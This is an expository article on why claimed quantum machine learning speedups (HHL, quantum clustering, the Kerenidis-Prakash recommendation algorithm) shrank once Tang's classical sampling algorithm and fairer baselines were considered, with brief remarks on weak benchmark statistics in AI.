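# How claimed algorithmic breakthroughs shrink under scrutiny, and what AI safety researchers can learn from quantum machine learning

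## What a claim of a faster or better method consists of

Quantum machine learning is the study of algorithms that would run on a quantum computer and find patterns in large datasets. One of the field's best-known claimed speedups was a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which Kerenidis and Prakash described in *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (2016). In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that no ordinary computer could do the task as fast. Tang tried for a year and failed, and in July 2018 posted an algorithm for ordinary computers that nearly matched the quantum one, as Aaronson recounts in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*.

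Kerenidis and Prakash's claim was true when they made it, but it shrank as classical algorithms, which run on ordinary computers, improved. Their algorithm had been exponentially faster than every classical algorithm then known. As UT Austin's *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager* describes, they had not proved that a fast classical algorithm could not exist.

### How costs grow

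Computer scientists describe an algorithm's speed by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Reading a list of n numbers takes n steps, and comparing every number with every other takes about n². Finding a name in an alphabetical list takes about log n steps, because checking the middle name of the remaining list rules out half of it. The table gives the step counts, with logarithms to base 2, and the times on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

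| Cost | n = one million | n = one billion |
|---|---|---|
| log n | 20 steps | 30 steps |
| (log n)⁴ | 160,000 steps (under a thousandth of a second) | 800,000 steps (under a thousandth of a second) |
| n | 1 million steps (a thousandth of a second) | 1 billion steps (one second) |
| n² | 1 trillion steps (17 minutes) | 1 billion billion steps (32 years) |

The speedup of a new method is the time the best known older method takes on a task divided by the time the new one takes. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, write it as S(N) = C(N)/Q(N), where C(N) and Q(N) are the times a classical and a quantum device need for a problem of size N. If the old method takes n steps and the new one takes log n, the old step count is exponential in the new one, and the speedup is exponential. It is a factor of about 50,000 when n is one million and 33 million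 when n is one billion. If the old method takes (log n)⁴ steps instead, the old step count is a fixed power of the new one, and the speedup is polynomial. The factor is still about 8,000 when n is one million, but it rises only to about 27,000 when n is one billion.

A method is polylogarithmic if the number of steps it takes grows like some power of log n. A method that takes (log n)¹⁰ steps qualifies, yet at one million items it needs about ten trillion steps, ten times as many as a method that takes n² steps, and it becomes faster than an n-step method only beyond about 5 × 10¹⁷ items. "Exponential" and "polynomial" describe what happens as n keeps growing, so they don't determine which program finishes first on a real data set.

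### A table of users and films

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Here four users have scored four films out of five.

| | Romantic comedy 1 | Romantic comedy 2 | Action film 1 | Action film 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The sixteen scores are made up of only two patterns. Every score is the average, 3, plus 2 if the film suits the user's taste or minus 2 if it doesn't. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, which is the square root of the sum of its sixteen squared entries. This is 12 for the pattern of 3s and 8 for the pattern of plus and minus 2s. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it, here two. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, here 12/8, or 1.5.

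Suppose Dev now marks the last film down from 5 to 4. The two main singular values hardly change (11.8 and 7.8), but a faint third pattern appears, with a singular value of about 0.53. The rank is now three and the condition number about 22. Dropping the faint pattern leaves nearly the same table, which is what it means for a matrix to have a good low-rank approximation. But the faint pattern causes trouble in solving a system of linear equations. That requires reversing the matrix's effect, which involves dividing by its singular values, so a very small one magnifies errors in the data.

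Real tables of this kind are enormous. Kerenidis and Prakash had in mind a shop with about 100 million users and one million products. That makes 10¹⁴ possible scores, and a machine that reads a billion of them a second needs more than a day to go through them once. They still expected the rank to be small, because people buy for a handful of reasons, such as price, quality and brand, and most customers resemble one of a few types. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is the True Promise of Quantum Computing?* (2025), Tang makes the point more concretely, saying that a combination of about ten other people's preferences explains one person's tastes very well. A shop doesn't know most of the scores, but it can guess them because the rank is low.

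### What a quantum computer holds and what it gives back

The state of a set of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of numbers called amplitudes, whose squares add up to one. Each extra qubit doubles the length of the list, so log₂(n) qubits hold n amplitudes. A million amplitudes need 20 qubits, and that shop's whole table needs 47. Ana's row, (5, 5, 1, 1), fits into two qubits once we divide each entry by the square root of 52. Amplitudes behave somewhat like probabilities, but they can be negative and cancel each other, and quantum algorithms get their power from arranging such cancellations.

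A measurement returns a single position in the list, with probability proportional to the square of the amplitude there, and uses up the state, so nobody can read off the whole list from one measurement. Measuring Ana's row returns each of the two romantic comedies 48% of the time and each action film 2% of the time. This works rather well for recommending a film, but it is impractical for finding out what Ana thinks of a particular film when the list is long. Aaronson points out in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* that learning one chosen entry generally means repeating the whole computation about n times, which eliminates the exponential speedup.

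Loading the data also takes operations. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of elementary operations needed to prepare an arbitrary state of q qubits on the order of 2^q, which is proportional to the number of amplitudes. With enough spare qubits, many of these operations can run in parallel, which shortens the loading time but does not reduce their number. Lists with structure, such as those that are mostly zeros, need fewer operations. But loading a million numbers without structure takes roughly a million operations, even if the algorithm that uses them has only 20 steps.

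The usual theoretical solution to this problem is quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed memory from which a quantum computer could read many stored values at once in superposition. But Tang (2019), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, notes that even when values can be read in superposition, turning an arbitrary list of n numbers into a quantum state takes at least on the order of √n steps, or about a thousand for a million entries. Kerenidis and Prakash therefore specified a data structure that stores extra sums alongside the scores, which reduces the preparation time to polylogarithmic.

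### Neural networks and benchmark scores

In AI, the methods being compared are mostly ways of training, testing or examining neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are the network's activations. A layer's activations for many inputs, written with one input per row, also form a matrix, which has a rank and singular values.

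The usual measure of such a network is its benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that match exactly. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which is low for a field that argues over single percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point lead over another model may well be luck.

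### The parts of a claim

The claim behind a headline like "exponentially faster recommendations" has five parts: a task, an input model, a baseline, a measure and a range of sizes.

The task a method performs is often narrower than its name suggests. Earlier recommendation systems reconstructed an approximation of the whole table of preferences, while Kerenidis and Prakash only sampled one good product for one user. They said so openly and argued, reasonably, that a shop needs nothing more. But their method should then be compared with the fastest classical method for the same restricted task. Aaronson had made this point about quantum algorithms for linear equations, which give limited information about the solutions of special systems. It is much less obvious that the restricted task has no fast classical method.

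An input model is the assumption about how an algorithm reads its data and which preparation goes uncounted. Most of a claimed result can depend on it. According to *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), without QRAM the time needed to load the data can leave the early quantum learning algorithms with a polynomial advantage at best. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang calls it "unfair" to compare a quantum algorithm that receives ready-made states with a classical one that receives a bare list. Tang proposes giving the classical algorithm sampling and query access, which lets it look up any entry, look up the length of any row (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and draw an entry with probability proportional to its square. A classical computer could then draw films from Ana's row with the same 48 and 2 percent odds as the measurement. AI methods have input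 models too, though people seldom use the term. One method may need the network's activations, and another may need thousands of hand-labelled examples.

The baseline is the existing or simple method that the new one is compared with. Rønnow and colleagues sort speedups by how demanding the baseline is. Grover's quantum search algorithm is provably faster than any classical search that looks up items in the same way, though the speedup is only quadratic. Shor's factoring algorithm is far faster than every known classical method, but nobody has proved that a fast classical one is impossible. Speedups over one particular classical algorithm rank lower because, as the paper notes, one can always get them by choosing a poor algorithm for comparison. A baseline can also be weak because nobody has worked on it. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) warns about advantage claims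 on problems that have had no classical study, where the baseline can change from one day to the next.

Time is the most common measure, but not the only one. The main result of *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) is that a small quantum computer can do a job that would require an exponentially larger classical machine, however long the classical machine ran. In Kapit, Love and colleagues' *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a team that selects features from cancer data cares more about the quality of the selection than about running time, because the data are precious and the runs few. By contrast, the same report describes a hypothetical problem where a laptop comes within 1% of the best answer in minutes, but the last 1% takes a supercomputer weeks. For planning a delivery route, that last 1% is probably not worth the extra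 computation.

The range of problem sizes tested matters because most claims extrapolate beyond it. Rønnow and colleagues show how extrapolation can go wrong by comparing two classical programs for the same optimization problem, simulated annealing and a variant that imitates quantum effects. They ran the variant for a fixed 10,000 sweeps per attempt at every problem size. That is far more than small problems need, so the variant's running time starts out high and then seems to grow slowly. As a result, it appears to have a speedup over simulated annealing that increases with size. When they used the best run length at each size, the apparent speedup became a slowdown. Benchmarks for language models can mislead in a similar way. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score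 does not predict performance on larger numbers.

### Three ways to shrink

A claim can shrink because the result is wrong, because the comparison was unfair, or because the result holds only under narrow conditions.

Plain error is the simplest case, provided that somebody can check for it. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025) requires that the output of a quantum computation can be validated before its speed is considered. It regards several experimental claims as unsubstantiated because no classical computer can verify the samples those experiments produced at full scale. Lanes, Beji and colleagues work at IBM and Pasqal, which build quantum computers and have an interest in how strict the standard is. A flaw doesn't always shrink a claim. Tang's paper mentions ambiguities in the 2016 analysis of one quantum step, but later work reached essentially the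 same result with a different algorithm.

If the comparison was unfair, the new method still works as described, but its advantage shrinks when the comparison is corrected. The quantum recommendation algorithm, for example, runs as fast as it did before 2018, but C(N), the classical running time in the speedup ratio, dropped once a classical algorithm could use the same data structure. Finding this required someone to work hard on the classical baseline, since rechecking the original proof would not have revealed it.

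When a claim depends on narrow conditions, the margin holds only for some inputs. Tang's own algorithm is an example. Its guarantee of good recommendations assumes that the shop already knows a constant fraction of all the scores, which Tang calls impractical. Standard methods for filling in a table have guarantees that require far fewer scores. For a table of rank 10 and a shop of the size that Kerenidis and Prakash describe, they require roughly one score in 100,000, or about ten per user, ignoring logarithmic factors.

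## 2008 to 2016: the quantum machine learning algorithms and their conditions

Most of the quantum machine learning algorithms of this period grew out of a method for solving linear equations. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) described the method, known as HHL after their initials, in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. A linear system has the form Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of n known numbers and x is the list of n unknowns. Any algorithm that writes out x needs at least n steps. HHL instead leaves the solution in the amplitudes of about log₂(n) qubits, and the user measures some property of it.

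### How HHL works

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. HHL works on symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues equal their singular values apart from sign, and a standard trick converts any other matrix into a symmetric one. To solve Ax = b, one splits b into eigenvectors, divides each piece by its eigenvalue and adds the results. Suppose A has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). A leaves (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 and its condition number is 2. The list b = (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Dividing by the eigenvalues doubles the second piece, which gives x = (1.5, −0.5).

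A quantum computer does the same thing in five steps:

1. It loads b into the amplitudes of a set of qubits.
2. It simulates a physical system whose behavior A determines, for many lengths of time in superposition. Each eigenvector piece of b then oscillates at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and a routine called phase estimation writes an estimate of that rate into a second set of qubits.
3. It rotates one extra qubit so that the amplitude for reading 1 is proportional to one divided by the eigenvalue.
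4. It reverses step 2 to clear the second set of qubits.
5. It measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the first set of qubits holds x. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed.

In the example, the attempt succeeds 62.5% of the time. When it succeeds, measuring the solution returns the first position 90% of the time and the second 10%, but doesn't reveal the minus sign. For a condition number κ, the chance of success can be as low as about 1/κ². Amplitude amplification, a generalization of Grover's search, reduces the number of repetitions to about κ.

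Harrow and colleagues put the total running time at about log(n)·s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row and ε is the error in the output state. In 2015 Aaronson gave it as roughly log(n)·κs/ε, which is closer to what later versions achieve. One of those versions, by Ambainis, reduced κ² to nearly κ but made the dependence on ε substantially worse, according to *Concrete resource analysis of the quantum linear system algorithm* (Scherer, Valiron and colleagues, 2015).

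For a million equations with ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 10 and an error of 1%, HHL needs about 20 million steps by its original formula, ignoring constant factors. The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical algorithm, needs about n·s·√κ·log(1/ε) steps in favorable cases, or 200 million. With a trillion equations, HHL needs 40 million steps and the conjugate gradient method needs 200 trillion. But these HHL counts cover only producing a quantum state. To estimate one number from that state to within ε, Harrow and colleagues repeat the whole procedure about 1/ε² times. For a million equations, that takes 200 billion steps, a thousand times as many as the classical method. On these assumptions, HHL is faster only beyond about 1.5 billion equations.

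### Aaronson's four conditions

Aaronson's 2015 essay lists four conditions that an application of HHL has to meet. Failing any one of them cancels the exponential speedup.

The computer must be able to load b quickly. If the numbers in b follow a simple formula, it can calculate them as it goes. If they are measured data, it needs a QRAM, and loading is still slow when a few entries are much larger than the rest. *Preconditioned quantum linear system algorithm* (Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse, 2013) describes a simple way to load b. The computer starts with equal amplitudes, looks up all the entries in superposition, and rotates an extra qubit in proportion to each entry. The load succeeds if the extra qubit reads 1. The probability of this is the average squared entry divided by the largest squared entry, which is close to one when the entries are similar in size and about one in a million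 when one entry in a million dominates. Even with amplitude amplification, loading an arbitrary list of n entries can take about √n steps.

That slowdown is unavoidable if the memory holds only a plain list, because loading a list with a single nonzero entry amounts to finding that entry, and an exponential speedup for unstructured search is provably impossible. So the QRAM must also hold partial sums of the squared entries, or pointers to the large entries. Aaronson adds that fetching data from a very large memory takes time, though people usually ignore this for classical computers too. He also says the memory must be passive, meaning it can't have a separate processor for every number it stores. A classical machine with that many processors could solve the whole system in about log²(n) steps, so there would be no need for a quantum computer.

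The simulation of A in step 2 must also be fast, which it is if A is sparse, with only a few nonzero entries in each row, and a QRAM holds their positions and values. In a full matrix of a million rows and columns, s is a million and s² is a trillion, so by the original formula HHL takes longer than reading every entry. Some matrices without zeros have enough structure to be simulated quickly anyway.

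A must also be well conditioned, and many useful matrices are not. Clader and colleagues consider the equations that engineers get by dividing a region of space into small cells. Without special treatment, the condition number κ of these equations grows like n in two dimensions, which eliminates the speedup. In three dimensions it grows like n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million equations. Harrow and colleagues showed that no quantum algorithm is likely to do much better than time proportional to κ. If one did, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem that a classical computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. HHL can skip the badly conditioned part of a system, but it then solves a different problem. It is also hard to guess which matrices are well conditioned. In the comments on his blog post about the essay, Aaronson guessed that random sparse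 matrices are, but a commenter signing as "aram" replied that their condition number probably grows as a power of their size.

Finally, the user must be satisfied with summary information about x, since learning even one chosen entry generally takes about n runs. A measurement can reveal the position of a very large entry, or how much x overlaps with a known list. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a system whose unknowns are all 1 or −1, where the output state can be used to estimate the fraction that are −1. Harrow and colleagues suggest testing whether two random processes settle into similar long-run states.

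### Sorting vectors into clusters

*Quantum algorithms for supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost, 2013) made some of the boldest claims of the period. Lloyd and his colleagues estimated that the world generated about 10¹⁸ bits of data a year. They wrote that a quantum state of 60 qubits could represent a year's data, and that a clustering analysis of it would take a few hundred operations.

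The basic task for Lloyd and colleagues is to decide which of two groups a new item belongs to. Each group has m examples, each example is a vector of n numbers, and the item goes to the group whose average is closer. Reading every number in one group takes mn steps. The quantum algorithm puts the new item and all the examples of a group into one superposition, then tests how much this state overlaps with a second state built from the vectors' lengths. The squared distance to the group's average is a known constant times the probability that the test succeeds. Lloyd and colleagues give a time of about log(mn)/ε, where ε is the allowed error, and compare it with classical methods whose time grows as a power of mn.

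Aaronson objected that if the computer prepares the states from plain lists in a QRAM, the entries have to be of similar size, and a classical computer can then estimate the same overlaps by random sampling. It picks a random example and a random position, multiplies the two entries it finds there, and averages many such products. No single entry is large enough to distort the average, so about 1/ε² draws are enough for an error of ε. Each draw takes about log(mn) steps, because specifying which number to fetch takes that many bits.

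With a million examples per group, a million numbers per example and an error of 0.01, log₂(mn) is about 40.

| Method | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one whole group | mn | 1 trillion |
| Classical sampling | log(mn)/ε² | 400,000 |
| Quantum algorithm | log(mn)/ε | 4,000 |

The quantum algorithm is 250 million times faster than a classical algorithm that reads a whole group, and that factor grows with the data. It is 100 times faster than a classical algorithm that samples the group, which a statistics student could write. This second factor is 1/ε, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the speedup over sampling is at most quadratic.

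Aaronson's argument covers only states that come from a plain list. It doesn't cover, for example, comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another. Each entry of a Fourier transform depends on every entry of the original list, so a few samples are of little use. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that a classical computer needs at least about √n/log(n) steps for this task, while a quantum computer needs about log(n). The speedup is exponential, provided that both lists look random on their own and neither has sharp peaks. Aaronson concludes that for such a speedup, a quantum computer must be able to create some superposition very quickly, while no classical computer can quickly create the corresponding probability distribution.

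Lloyd and colleagues also extended their claim to k-means clustering, in which the computer finds the groups itself. The fastest version again outputs a quantum state rather than a list of which item belongs to which group. It relies on an adiabatic algorithm, which changes a physical system slowly enough for it to end in a state that encodes the answer. Lloyd and colleagues call the algorithm's average performance an open question.

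### The case for the algorithms

The best argument for HHL is a proof that it can carry out any quantum computation. Harrow and colleagues show how to turn a quantum program of T operations on q qubits into a linear system of roughly T·2^q equations, with few nonzero entries per row and a condition number proportional to T. Solving this system amounts to running the program for a random number of steps. With probability at least one in ten, that number falls in a stretch where the program has finished and its result can be measured. A classical algorithm that matched HHL on all sparse, well-conditioned systems could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which few researchers believe is possible.

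HHL almost certainly has an exponential speedup on some linear systems, but it is unclear whether anyone needs to solve them. Aaronson calls these systems extremely artificial, and argues that if one encodes Shor's factoring algorithm as a linear system, the speedup comes from Shor's algorithm. When a blog reader asked how large a system would be needed to break present-day cryptography, Aaronson guessed about 10^10,000 equations. A quantum computer would need a few tens of thousands of qubits to hold a system that size, and running Shor's algorithm directly would still be better.

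Aaronson also says that the original papers usually stated the conditions and that secondhand accounts left them out. Harrow and colleagues do discuss all four, and they say that the speedup is exponential only when κ and 1/ε are polylogarithmic in n. Aaronson's description fits the clustering paper less well. Lloyd and colleagues mention the QRAM and the partial sums in the body of the paper, but the abstract promises an exponential speedup without mentioning either. Other specialists were more cautious. *Quantum Algorithms for Nearest-Neighbor Methods for Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (2014), which appeared six months later, still lists exponential speedups for machine learning as an open question.

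### One application from start to finish

As of 2015, Aaronson knew of only one attempt to meet all the conditions in a real application. Clader and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, proposed using HHL to calculate radar cross sections, which measure how strongly an object reflects radar and are used in designing stealth aircraft. The finite element method divides the space around the object into small cells and turns the equations of electromagnetism into a linear system. For a regular shape, the computer can calculate the matrix entries from the geometry of the cells, so it doesn't need a QRAM. The matrix is sparse because each cell touches only a few others. The user wants a single number, which depends on the overlap between the solution x and a known list.

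Clader and colleagues dealt with the remaining problem, the condition number, by preconditioning, which means multiplying both sides of Ax = b by a matrix that roughly undoes A. The resulting system is much better conditioned, and the quantum computer can compute the extra matrix row by row as needed. They concluded that the algorithm was exponentially faster than the best classical one.

Montanaro and Pallister (2015), in *Quantum algorithms and the finite element method*, found that the exponential speedup becomes a polynomial one for problems in ordinary space. Clader and colleagues had treated the number of equations and the accuracy as independent, but engineers use more cells to get a more accurate answer. A quantum computer can handle an enormous number of cells efficiently, but it is slow to extract a precise number from the final state, which nearly cancels the advantage. With ideal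 preconditioning, the classical time to reach an error of ε in D dimensions grows like (1/ε)^(D/2) and the quantum time like 1/ε. In three dimensions, 100 times more accuracy therefore takes 1,000 times longer on a classical computer and 100 times longer on a quantum one. In two dimensions, both times grow at the same rate. Montanaro and Pallister studied a general class of equations with smooth solutions, not the radar problem itself, and they found larger speedups in high dimensions, for example in pricing financial options on many assets.

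Scherer and colleagues counted the operations needed for a two-dimensional target and 332,020,680 equations, the size beyond which a rough comparison predicted that the quantum algorithm would be faster. For an error of 0.01, the program needed about 10²⁵ operations one after another, or 10²⁹ including those needed to calculate the entries of the matrix and the lists. At a billion operations a second, 10²⁹ operations take about three trillion years.

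Parker, O'Donoughue and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Practical Feasibility of the Clader-Jacobs-Sprouse Quantum Algorithm*, combined this count with estimates for future hardware and calculated a running time of 100 million times the age of the universe. They still call the algorithm somewhat promising, because of its exponential speedup and because newer subroutines could greatly reduce the resources it needs. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) presents one such subroutine, for which the time to produce the output state grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. This would greatly reduce the operation count, but it would not restore the exponential speedup that Montanaro and Pallister removed, since reading a number out of the state still takes time that grows as a power of 1/ε.

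### Kerenidis and Prakash's recommendation system

Kerenidis and Prakash avoided most of these problems by choosing a task that doesn't involve solving equations. They start from a table of users and products, with a 1 wherever a product would be a good recommendation for a user and a 0 everywhere else. A shop knows only some of the entries, so it fills the gaps with zeros and scales up the entries it knows to compensate. If the true table is close to one of low rank, a few strong patterns account for most of it, while the errors from the missing entries are spread thinly over many faint patterns. Keeping only the strong patterns therefore gives a table close to the true one. A product drawn at random from a user's row of that table, with probability proportional to the square of its entry, is usually a good recommendation.

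How often a recommendation is good depends on how close the true table is to low rank. If the best low-rank approximation has a relative error of 1%, Kerenidis and Prakash's bound on the share of bad recommendations is also about 1%, averaged so that users who like many products count for more. At an error of 3% the bound is 14%, and at 10% it guarantees nothing. Like the classical algorithm of 2018, their algorithm needs a constant fraction of all the table's entries. With a million products, even 1% would mean 10,000 ratings per customer. Kerenidis and Prakash point out that earlier classical methods with proven guarantees also needed a constant fraction of the entries.

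To make the data loadable, they store each user's row as a binary tree. The leaves hold the squared entries with their signs, and every node above holds the sum of the two below it. Ana's scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 from the earlier example give leaves of 25, 25, 1 and 1, then sums of 50 and 2, and 52 at the top. The quantum computer loads the row from the top down. It rotates the first qubit to split the squared amplitude between the two halves in the ratio 50 to 2, then rotates the second qubit to divide each half equally. A row of a million products takes 20 such rotations. Large entries cause no difficulty, because the sums show which branches contain them. If Ana raises her last score from 1 to 4, the shop changes only that leaf and the two sums above it, to 16, 17 and 67. Another tree holds the totals for all the users. Converting an existing list into this form takes time proportional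 to its length, but a shop can avoid doing this all at once by storing each rating in the tree as it arrives.

To make a recommendation, the computer loads the user's row and estimates, in superposition, the singular value of each pattern in it. It marks the patterns with singular values below a threshold, reverses the estimation and measures the mark. If the strong patterns remain, it measures the row and gets a product. Otherwise it starts again, which happens only a few times for most users. Because the algorithm never divides by a singular value, small ones don't cause problems. Dev's changed score raised the condition number of the earlier table from 1.5 to 22 by adding a faint pattern, which this procedure would discard.

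The running time of Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum recommendation algorithm is polynomial in the rank, which they expected to be at most 100, and polylogarithmic in the numbers of users and products. The classical systems in their comparison first prepare a low-rank approximation of the table of users and products, which takes time polynomial in the table's size. Each recommendation then takes about as many steps as the number of products times the rank, or 100 million for a million products and rank 100.

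Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm looked like the strongest candidate for a useful exponential speedup because it met all of Aaronson's conditions. The tree handled loading, the matrix didn't have to be sparse, the condition number didn't matter, and the shop needed only one sample as output. Tang later wrote that it was a complete algorithm that could be compared directly with classical ones. In January 2018, *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* described it as a significant speedup for a real-world application, but added that there was no convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same. The proof that HHL can run any quantum program didn't provide one, because it uses invertible matrices, which have full rank, and Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm gives good recommendations only when the rank is low.

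## 2018: a classical algorithm matches the flagship quantum one

Aaronson wanted Tang to prove a lower bound, showing that a classical computer, even one that makes random choices, must look up a number of ratings that grows as a power of the table's size before it can recommend a product. Aaronson writes that this seemed obvious because Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm uses phase estimation, which is also at the core of Shor's factoring algorithm. Without phase estimation, a classical computer seemed to have to do linear algebra on the whole table. Tang gives a slightly different reason. Estimating singular values is not especially difficult, but it was hard to believe that anyone could do it without reading all the data, since researchers working on low-rank approximation had often settled for algorithms that do read it all.

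After about a year of failed proofs, Tang told Aaronson that phase estimation did not look essential, because a classical computer could get a similar effect by sampling a tiny part of the table at random. Aaronson was skeptical at first. Tang was uneasy too, because the hard part of the method had been published some twenty years earlier, and it seemed unlikely that everyone had missed the easy part.

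A few weeks before the paper appeared, Aaronson flew Tang to Berkeley to explain the result to the many specialists attending a quantum computing program at the Simons Institute. The audience included Kerenidis and Prakash, who knew the quantum algorithm better than anyone. Aaronson waited until four hours of lectures and questions had produced a consensus that the argument was solid before advising Tang to put it online. The paper is dated 10 July 2018, a little over two years after the quantum algorithm, which *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) dates to 29 March 2016. The Berkeley audience had checked only the proof, and Aaronson's post announcing the result asked for volunteers to implement the algorithm and test it.

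### What the tree gives a classical computer

Kerenidis and Prakash designed their tree of partial sums so that a quantum computer could load a user's row quickly. Tang noticed that a classical computer can use the same tree to imitate a measurement of the loaded state. In Ana's tree, the computer goes left from the top with probability 50/52 and right with probability 2/52, then picks one of the two leaves below with equal probability. This gives each film the same probability as the quantum measurement does. Tang's doctoral thesis, *Quantum Machine Learning Without Any Quantum* (2023), states more generally that data structures that let a quantum computer prepare a state efficiently also let a classical computer efficiently sample the results of measuring it.

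So the tree provides the sampling and query access that Tang proposed as the classical input model. For a list x, the computer can look up any entry xᵢ and the length ‖x‖, and it can draw position i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖². For a table, it can also draw a user with probability proportional to the squared length of that user's row. The input model doesn't require the entries to be in memory, as long as the computer can work each one out on request.

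Sampling access makes some hard tasks easy. Suppose a list of a million entries contains a single 1 and the rest are zeros. A computer that can only look up entries needs half a million lookups on average to find the 1, while a computer with sampling access finds it in one draw. The same search problem makes it slow to load an arbitrary list into a quantum state. The tree solves this problem for both classical and quantum computers, so a comparison that gives the tree only to the quantum computer makes a speedup from the tree look like a quantum speedup.

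Building the tree that gives sampling access requires reading all the data, but the quantum computer needs the tree as well. When a list is simple enough to load without a tree, sampling from it tends to be simple too. If every entry is 1 or −1, for example, the classical computer can pick a position at random.

Le Gall (2023), in *Robust Dequantization of the Quantum Singular Value Transformation*, agrees that this kind of sampling is a reasonable classical analogue of the access that many quantum algorithms assume. But Le Gall points out that earlier classical proofs assumed exact sampling probabilities, whereas quantum algorithms tolerate small errors in their input states. Le Gall extended these proofs to approximate probabilities for recommendation systems and other applications.

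### Shrinking the table

Given the tree, Tang's algorithm recommends a product in four steps:

1. It draws some rows and columns of the table at random, favoring those with large entries, and forms a small matrix from them.
2. It finds the patterns and singular values of the small matrix by ordinary methods and discards the faint patterns.
3. It estimates how much of each remaining pattern the user's row contains.
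4. It draws a product from that mixture of patterns.

Steps 1 and 2 come almost unchanged from *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations* (Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, 1998). In the table of four users and four films, every row has a squared length of 52, so each user has a one in four chance of being picked in each draw. Suppose the computer draws Ana's row, (5, 5, 1, 1), and Cleo's, (1, 1, 5, 5). It then multiplies every score in these rows by √2, so that their squared lengths add up to 208, the total for the whole table.

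To draw a column, the computer picks one of the two rows at random, then picks a film from that row with probability proportional to the film's squared score. Each film again has a one in four chance. If the two draws produce one romantic comedy and one action film, rescaling by √2 again gives a matrix with rows (10, 2) and (2, 10). Its singular values are 12 and 8, the same as those of the full table.

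The small matrix also yields (1, 1) and (1, −1), which mean that the computer should add Ana's and Cleo's rows to get one pattern and subtract Cleo's from Ana's to get the other. The sum is (6, 6, 6, 6) and the difference is (4, 4, −4, −4). Dividing the sum by 12 and the difference by 8 scales them to length one, giving (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Writing out a pattern for a shop with a million products would take a million steps, so the computer stores only the recipe, such as "Ana plus Cleo, divided by 12", and can work out any entry with two lookups.

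That was a lucky draw. If the computer had drawn Ana and Ben, who have the same taste, it would have found a single pattern with a singular value of 14.4 and no sign that anyone likes action films. With two draws, both users share a taste half the time. With ten draws, the chance that all ten do is one in 512.

Fainter patterns take more rows to detect. The patterns in a table A are determined by a second table, AᵀA, which has an entry for each pair of products. That entry is the sum, over all users, of one product's score times the other's. Each drawn row, suitably rescaled, gives an unbiased estimate of all these sums. Averaging the estimates from ℓ rows leaves an error of about ‖A‖²/√ℓ, however many users there are, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. A pattern with singular value σ contributes a term of size σ² to AᵀA, so detecting it takes more than about (‖A‖²/σ²)² rows.

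In a table with 100 equally strong patterns, each accounts for 1% of ‖A‖², so the computer needs more than about 10,000 rows, whether the shop has a million users or a billion. With a million equally strong patterns, it would need more than 10¹² rows, so it might as well read the whole table. The method therefore works only when the rank is low or a low-rank approximation is good enough.

### Estimating an inner product from a few entries

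To measure how much of a pattern Ben's row contains, the computer needs the inner product of two lists, which is the sum of their position-by-position products. Calculating it exactly takes as many steps as there are products, but Tang's algorithm estimates it by sampling.

The vectors x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2) have inner product 3·1 + 4·2 = 11, and the squared length of x is 25. The computer draws a position i with probability pᵢ = xᵢ²/‖x‖² and records xᵢyᵢ/pᵢ, which equals ‖x‖²·yᵢ/xᵢ.

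| Position | Probability | Recorded value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/25 = 0.36 | 25 · 1/3 ≈ 8.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 16/25 = 0.64 | 25 · 2/4 = 12.5 | 8 |

The average recorded value is 3 + 8 = 11, the true inner product. The average equals the inner product for any two lists, because multiplying each value xᵢyᵢ/pᵢ by its probability pᵢ gives xᵢyᵢ.

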